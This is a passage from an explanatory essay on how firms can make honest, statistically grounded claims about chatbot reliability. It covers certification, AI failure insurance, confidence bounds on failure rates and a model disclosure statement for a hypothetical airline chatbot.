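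AIUC is more careful about what its certificate means than some of the firms that sell audits for it. BSI says on its sales page that certification helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. It also said that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up the product properly. If the airline bought a certified chatbot and connected it to last year's refund policy, the chatbot would give wrong answers even though its certificate was genuine.

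The airline could make the certificate more informative by publishing the results behind it. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists the evidence that companies typically supply for D002, which includes a report of the method and findings. If that report included how the testers chose the conversations, how many they graded and how many failed, readers could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

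### Paying for the failures that remain

Because every chatbot will sometimes fail, some people in the insurance business would have insurers pay for the failures that an audit can't rule out. An insurer risks its own money on its judgement, which answers part of the critics' complaint that auditors lose nothing by being lenient. It can charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers who wanted electrical equipment tested.

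The airline could buy liability insurance to cover its legal costs and any compensation it owed to customers the chatbot misled. Or the chatbot's supplier could give the airline a performance warranty, promising to pay if the chatbot fell short of an agreed measure. An insurer can back the warranty, so that the airline still gets its money if the supplier can't pay.

How much either is worth depends on its terms. A policy usually has a deductible, which is the part of a loss the buyer bears, and a limit on the total payment. If the airline's deductible were $10,000 for each claim, the insurer would pay nothing for a thousand disputes the size of Moffatt's. Policies also commonly exclude faults the buyer already knew about and any fines, and an insurer may refuse to pay if the buyer didn't report a change to the system.

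The trigger for payment matters as much. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance against AI failures, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers had fallen from 95% to 85%. A policy like this covers a decline in performance. If the chatbot got one answer in 20 wrong at the start, a single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received would not by itself trigger a payment, because some errors were expected.

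Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but thousands of companies may rent the same model, and a bad update could mislead all their customers in the same week. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company's ordinary liability policy may therefore no longer cover its chatbot, and the company should check before telling anyone it has insurance.

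Even generous insurance cover is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Suppose two companies each run a chatbot. The first chatbot has 5,000 serious failures a month, but only one misled customer in 100 notices and claims. The second has 100 serious failures a month, and half of those customers claim. Each produces 50 claims a month, which at $500 a claim costs $25,000. An insurer that looked only at claims would charge both companies the same premium, although the first chatbot fails 50 times as often.

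A promise to pay for errors is still worth making. The airline could tell customers, "If our chatbot misstates our refund terms, we will honour what it told you." Customers would then not have to prove that the airline had been careless, as Moffatt had to. The promise can be truthful whatever the chatbot's failure rate, as long as the airline keeps it. It works best when money can make up for the harm. Refunding the ticket would do little for a passenger who missed a funeral because of wrong visa advice.

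### An estimate that passes and a bound that doesn't

A company that wants to say how often its chatbot fails has to decide in advance what evidence would justify the claim. In Zhao's invented example, a billing chatbot misses its 2.5% limit because the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.9%, even though the estimate is only 1.8%. Before the test, the company had to set that limit and define what the chatbot can do, what counts as one test and what counts as a serious failure. The chatbot can recommend passing a case to a human agent but can't change accounts. One test is one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends with an answer, a handover, the customer giving up or the conversation reaching a set length. A serious failure is materially incorrect advice, the disclosure of private account details or a false statement that the problem is solved.

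About 12 serious failures in 670 independent conversations would give both the estimate and the bound. A marketing department might compare only the estimate with the limit and wrongly announce that the chatbot had passed.

The company can truthfully say, "Serious failures occur in fewer than 3% of billing conversations, with 95% confidence," if the test conversations were representative. To support a figure of 2.5%, it would need about 1,450 test conversations in total, assuming the share of failures stayed at 1.8%.

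The company also has to report every test it ran. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% has at most a 5% chance of passing one such test by luck. If the company runs four separate tests and publishes only the best result, the chance of having a pass to publish rises to as much as 19%, so the claim would mislead customers even if the published numbers were correct.

### Rewriting the airline's claim

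If the airline's website says, "Our AI assistant has passed an independent audit, so you can rely on its answers," the claim about the audit may be true, but passing an audit doesn't show that customers can rely on the answers. What the airline can truthfully say depends on the evidence it has.

| What the airline has | What it can say | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "A certifier found that the way we manage AI meets this standard." | That the chatbot's answers are accurate |
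| An AIUC-1 certificate for its own chatbot | "An accredited auditor checked these controls, and AIUC tested the chatbot on these dates." | That failures are rarer than some figure |
| An unsuccessful attack by red-teamers | "Testers spent ten days trying to obtain passengers' details and did not succeed." | That nobody can obtain them |
| A graded random sample of conversations | A failure rate with an upper bound | That the rate will hold after a major change |
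| Insurance or a warranty | "We will pay for these losses, up to this amount." | That such losses are rare |

For a claim about reliability, the airline needs the graded sample. Say that graders read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from October and find two serious failures. The auditor has also hidden 100 known failures among the conversations, and the graders have caught 80 of them. The raw upper bound for two failures in 10,000 is 6.3 in 10,000. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for missed failures raises it to 7.9. The airline could then publish this statement:

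> In October 2026, an audit firm that we chose and paid graded 10,000 randomly selected conversations between customers and version 4.2 of our website chatbot. The firm counted it as a serious failure if the chatbot gave false information about a fare, refund or travel requirement that could leave a customer who acted on it worse off, made a wrong refund decision, or revealed another passenger's details. The firm found two such failures. Allowing for failures that the graders may have missed, we estimate that 2 or 3 conversations in 10,000 had a serious failure, and we are 95% confident that the rate was below 8 in 10,000. The result applies to customers who write to us in English. It expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions or what the refund tool can do, or if a major disruption changes what customers ask about. We commissioned no other audit of this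 version.

Each part prevents a particular misunderstanding. The version number keeps the airline from using the result to advertise next year's chatbot. Readers can see from the definition that clumsy wording didn't count, and knowing who paid helps them decide how much to trust the auditor. The last sentence rules out publishing only the best of several tests.

Deciding what should end the claim takes the most judgement. AIUC recommends reassessment after changes to the model, the instructions, the documents a system retrieves, its tools, its permissions and the customers it serves, among other things. If the airline applied that list strictly, its claim would lapse whenever someone updated a fare. It could instead treat routine updates as part of normal operation, since some took place during October's conversations, and require a new audit if it changed how the chatbot finds or uses the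 documents.

Few airlines would want to publish this statement while their competitors wrote only "independently audited". The upper bound allows for almost 800 serious failures a month, which looks worse than a competitor's audit badge even if the competitor's chatbot fails far more often. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring any company that advertises an audit of its chatbot to state the failure rate, the upper bound and what counted as a failure, or to say that the audit did not measure a failure rate.

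Most customers won't read a paragraph of conditions, so the airline also needs a version that fits in the chat window: "In October, about 3 in 10,000 conversations contained a serious error. If this chatbot misstates our refund terms, we will honour what it told you. You can save a copy of this conversation here." The first sentence can link to the full statement, and the saved copy gives customers the kind of evidence Moffatt had in a screenshot.
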